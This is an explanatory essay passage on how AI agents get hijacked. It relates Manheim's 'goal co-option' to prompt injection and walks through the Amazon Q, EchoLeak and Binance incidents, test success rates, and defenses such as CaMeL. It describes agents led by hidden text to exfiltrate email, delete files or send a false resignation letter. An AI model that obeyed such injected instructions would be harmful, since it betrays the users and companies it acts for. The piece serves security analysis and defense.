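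Recent taxonomies of multi-agent failure no longer use Goodhart's law. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and treats security as one of seven risk factors that can cause them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts with systems under a single authority and describes two kinds of failure in them, miscoordination and contagion. Contagion covers anything harmful that spreads from agent to agent, so malicious instructions and honest mistakes fall into the same class. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarizes MAST, which classifies failures in designed systems with one owner as faulty specification, misalignment between agents or faulty verification.

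The last column of this table is inferred from each scheme's categories, because only Manheim's of these works uses the term "goal co-option".

| Work | Basis for sorting | Where an opponent's rewrite of the reward function would go |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Garrabrant | What breaks the link between goal and metric | Adversarial, on a loose reading |
| Manheim | How agents' actions lead to failure | Goal co-option |
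| Krakovna and Kumar | Where the true and implemented objectives diverge | Close to tampering, but done by an outsider |
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | The agents' goals and the intended behavior | Security, as a risk factor |
| *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* | Whether the agent degrades its evaluation | Outside both regimes |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | How failures arise between agents | Contagion, if it spreads between agents |

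Classifying failures by comparing agents' goals works especially poorly when an attacker rewrites a reward function. Before the attack, the purchasing agent and C's owner have conflicting goals. Afterwards, the agent's reward favors C, so the two no longer conflict and may even appear to cooperate. The company is wronged, but the comparison leaves it out if only the agents are counted.

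## Are AI agents being hijacked in this way now, and what prevents it?

In 2019 Manheim told designers and users to expect others to exploit "many currently successful but naive agents." He wrote that failures up to then had been "minimally disruptive," and he thought this was because the agents were still rudimentary. Attackers have since learned to redirect AI agents, usually by writing something that the agents will read. Manheim's definition of goal co-option describes a different route, in which the attacker takes control of the machine an agent runs on.

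### Prompt injection and "Agent Goal Hijack"

This technique is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any web page or email as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which parts the model should obey. An attacker can write to the model themselves (direct injection) or leave instructions in an outside source for an agent to open (indirect injection).

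OWASP, a security community known for its ranked lists of software risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. The first is "Agent Goal Hijack." *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, defines it as what happens when an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives." The attacker hides a new goal in a PDF, an email, a stored document or another agent's output, and the agent changes its plan to pursue that goal.

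That sounds much like goal co-option, but the two terms probably developed separately. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario trace the list to OWASP's own work on agent threats since February 2025 and don't mention Manheim. OWASP's press release (2025) doesn't mention him either, and it calls the risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking". Manheim similarly wavered between "goal" and "behavior" in 2018.

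Whether prompt injection counts as goal co-option depends on what it means for an opponent to control a system that the victim "relies on." An email assistant relies on a mailbox that anyone can send messages to, but sending a message doesn't give the sender control of the mailbox. The sender can't delete other messages, change the assistant's settings or read its replies.

The test of restoring the victim's machinery to its approved state leads to the same conclusion, because an accurate backup would also restore the malicious email, just as it would restore a fake review. In terms of access, then, prompt injection belongs with input spoofing.

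A fake review misleads an agent about which product is good, but the agent still looks for good products. An injected instruction gives the agent a different task, and it needn't contain any false statement about the world. The attacker achieves roughly what they could by editing the reward function, with no more access than a reviewer has.

Some injections do give the attacker control of the agent's machinery. Many agents keep a long-term memory of notes that they consult in later tasks. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text enters that memory and influences answers weeks later. Although the attacker starts with only a piece of text, the result is close to Manheim's model 5.3, because the agent's own stored data have changed and deleting the false note would fix the problem.

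### Three incidents

The clearest case of an attacker altering an agent's own software involves Amazon Q, a coding assistant that can run commands on a programmer's computer. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the assistant's extension for a popular editor, and Amazon shipped the altered version as an official release. The added code would have given the assistant instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said in a security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that it had changed nothing in customers' systems.

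Manheim's model 5.1 doesn't fit exactly, because an assistant like Amazon Q doesn't use a reward function while it works. Its goals come from its earlier training and the instructions its software supplies, so adding instructions to the software is the nearest equivalent to changing a reward function. Amazon fixed the problem by restoring its code and releasing a clean version.

OWASP's leaders nevertheless put Amazon Q under "Tool Misuse." Their example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's email and documents. In the variant Sotiropoulos outlines, an attacker emails a company, and an employee later asks Copilot to summarize the thread. Hidden text in the email then causes Copilot to collect earlier emails and attachments and send them outside the company. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Copilot acts with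 the employee's permissions, so ordinary access controls don't stop it.

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025 and said no customers had been affected. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that hidden prompts "turned copilots into silent exfiltration engines," but this describes something researchers showed to be possible. They also cite Amazon Q for "destructive outputs," though the code failed and never produced any.

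In the third incident, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, but the connection with goal co-option is uncertain. Muncaster (2026), quoting the exchange's investigation in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that a fake recruiter approached a Binance engineer in September and persuaded him to download an interview assignment containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, then used that tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues on the wallet team.

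One of those colleagues had a credential for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used it to run a script against the service that approves transfers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they drained 233.46 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the total.

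Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The published accounts don't explain what the compromise involved. This was goal co-option if the attackers changed the tool's instructions or output so that it worked against the employees it served. If they only used the tool as the engineer could have, it did what its apparent user asked, and the theft is a case of stolen access, which counts as goal co-option only under the overly broad, literal reading of the definition.

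Some of the coverage overstates AI's role. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames letting AI write one's software. His evidence is that in June a wallet engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other programs. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours of the theft, mentions a compromised laptop but no AI tool.

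The security executive Ori Segal gives a more cautious account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI, and that of the other steps, "none of it required a model." He also calls the attack the first large incident in the public record to raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's AI tools.

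| Incident | What the attacker controlled | Closest of Manheim's models | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Code in an official release | 5.1, changing the reward function | None, because the code failed to run |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email that Copilot would read | 4.1, input spoofing, with an effect like 5.1 | None reported |
| Binance, October 2026 | An engineer's computer and, through it, an internal AI tool | Unclear | About $6.3 billion stolen, with the tool as one step among several |

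The only clear case of co-option did no damage, and the costly case may have been something else. Whether the description "minimally disruptive" still holds depends largely on what happened inside Binance's tool.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

Controlled tests measure how easily agents can be hijacked better than real incidents do, because outside tests nobody counts the attempts that fail. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, banking, travel bookings and chat messages. Each trial gives the agent a legitimate task and hides an instruction in the data it has to read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction.

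The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11 percent of the time, but a new one the testers developed for this model succeeded 81 percent of the time. The low success rate of known attacks was therefore a poor guide to how well the agent would resist someone who studied it. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

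A much larger study, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), pointed the same way. It reported on a public competition in which people attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000, or about one in 30, got an agent to break its rules. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure and some targets are harder than others. Still, the study found that for most of the forbidden behaviors, attackers succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

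They also found little relation between an agent's resistance and its size or general ability. Manheim's forecast singled out naive agents, but in these tests more sophisticated agents weren't much better protected. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages describe agents of 2024 and 2025. The advantage attackers get from being able to adapt and try again doesn't depend on a particular model.

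### When the attacker is another agent

Manheim wrote about agents exploiting one another. A person was behind each of the incidents above, but AI systems can carry out attacks too. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI described a language model it had trained with reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in the company's web browser. The attacking model writes an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the browser agent, and revises it based on the response. In one attack it found, a user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

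This shows that one AI agent can learn to redirect another without a person writing each attack. But OpenAI chose the target and the aim, and used the results to strengthen the browser, so it isn't evidence that agents attack each other for their own purposes.

Attackers have a more direct route when agents work together. Sotiropoulos gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description. Other agents treat it as legitimate and send it messages, which it can alter before passing them on. In Manheim's terms, this would be output interception for the agent that sent the message and data interception for the one that received it. OWASP's launch post names a real case for six of its ten risks, but not for insecure communication between agents.

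### Limiting, isolating and supervising the victim

The first remedy Manheim surveys is to make agents optimize less. A satisficing agent accepts any option that is good enough. A quantilizer, an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, picks at random from the options that score highest. Manheim thinks such designs can keep an agent from exploiting others or overoptimizing by accident, but that they are "not effective as a defense against exploitative agents."

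The purchasing example shows why, but also suggests that he slightly overstates the point. Suppose the agent picks at random between its two highest-scoring suppliers. Normally these are A and B, so the average quality of the parts is 7.5, compared with 9 if it always chose the best supplier. After the opponent adds the bonus for C, the top two are C and A, and average quality drops to 6. An agent that maximized the altered reward would get 3. Choosing at random therefore reduces the damage from an attack, but it also lowers quality when there is no attack. Half the orders still go to C, and an opponent who can edit the reward function can probably edit the selection rule too. Random choice also gives no protection if the opponent intercepts the agent's output.

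Complete isolation would prevent hijacking because, as Manheim notes, an AI sealed off from the world can't interact with other agents, provided it doesn't escape. But an assistant that answers email can't be sealed off. Manheim sees more promise in formal guarantees where people understand a system thoroughly, as with the physics of keeping cars from colliding, but extending these to less well-understood fields is hard.

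He doubts human oversight because many systems already act too fast for it, and because a supervisor won't be better at spotting exploitation than people generally are. OWASP's list includes a risk that illustrates the second reason. Someone corrupts an AI assistant's memory, the assistant reports that it has checked the company's policy, and a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment as a result.

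Manheim was probably too pessimistic about repairs. He thought that once unsafe systems were in use, safer approaches couldn't stop such failures "short of recalling them." Amazon and Microsoft both fixed their particular vulnerabilities with software updates, though neither update solved prompt injection in general.

### Present defenses

Developers have tried to train models to ignore injected instructions, to word prompts to make models wary of outside text, and to filter out attacks before the model reads them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against injections and against prompts that get models to break their safety rules. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defenses had success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of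 the time.

A stronger approach separates instructions from data by design, so that security doesn't depend on the model's judgment. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. One language model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted emails or web pages and only extracts items such as a date or an address. The software that runs the program records where each item came from and blocks any action that breaks a security policy, such as sending a private document to an address that a stranger supplied.

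With these guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for a system with no defense. That modest loss fits Manheim's warning that there would always be pressure to put performance ahead of safety. CaMeL would block an attack like EchoLeak, because a request for a summary produces a program with no step for sending mail. But false information in an email could still make the summary wrong. CaMeL also wouldn't help if an intruder rewrote its code, so it protects against the borderline form of goal co-option, while conventional security must protect against the central form.

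Restricted permissions help against both forms by limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Sotiropoulos recommends giving agents only the tools a task needs, requiring approval for individual actions, and issuing credentials that work for a single workflow. He offers no measurements, but a narrower token would have kept the attacker out of Amazon's code. Segal blames the Binance incident on an overly broad permission to deploy software. He told The Jerusalem Post that running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer) "removes the entire attack."

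Integrity checks are the most direct answer to Manheim's models because they detect changes to the system itself. Sotiropoulos advises developers to sign an agent's goals and software components cryptographically, fix the versions they use, and validate anything before it enters an agent's memory. A signed record of supplier scores, for instance, would reveal that an intruder had changed C's score from 3 to 10. But a signature proves only who approved the code or data. The altered version of Amazon Q was an official Amazon release, so customers who checked its source would have found nothing wrong. Amazon needed to catch the change before publishing it.
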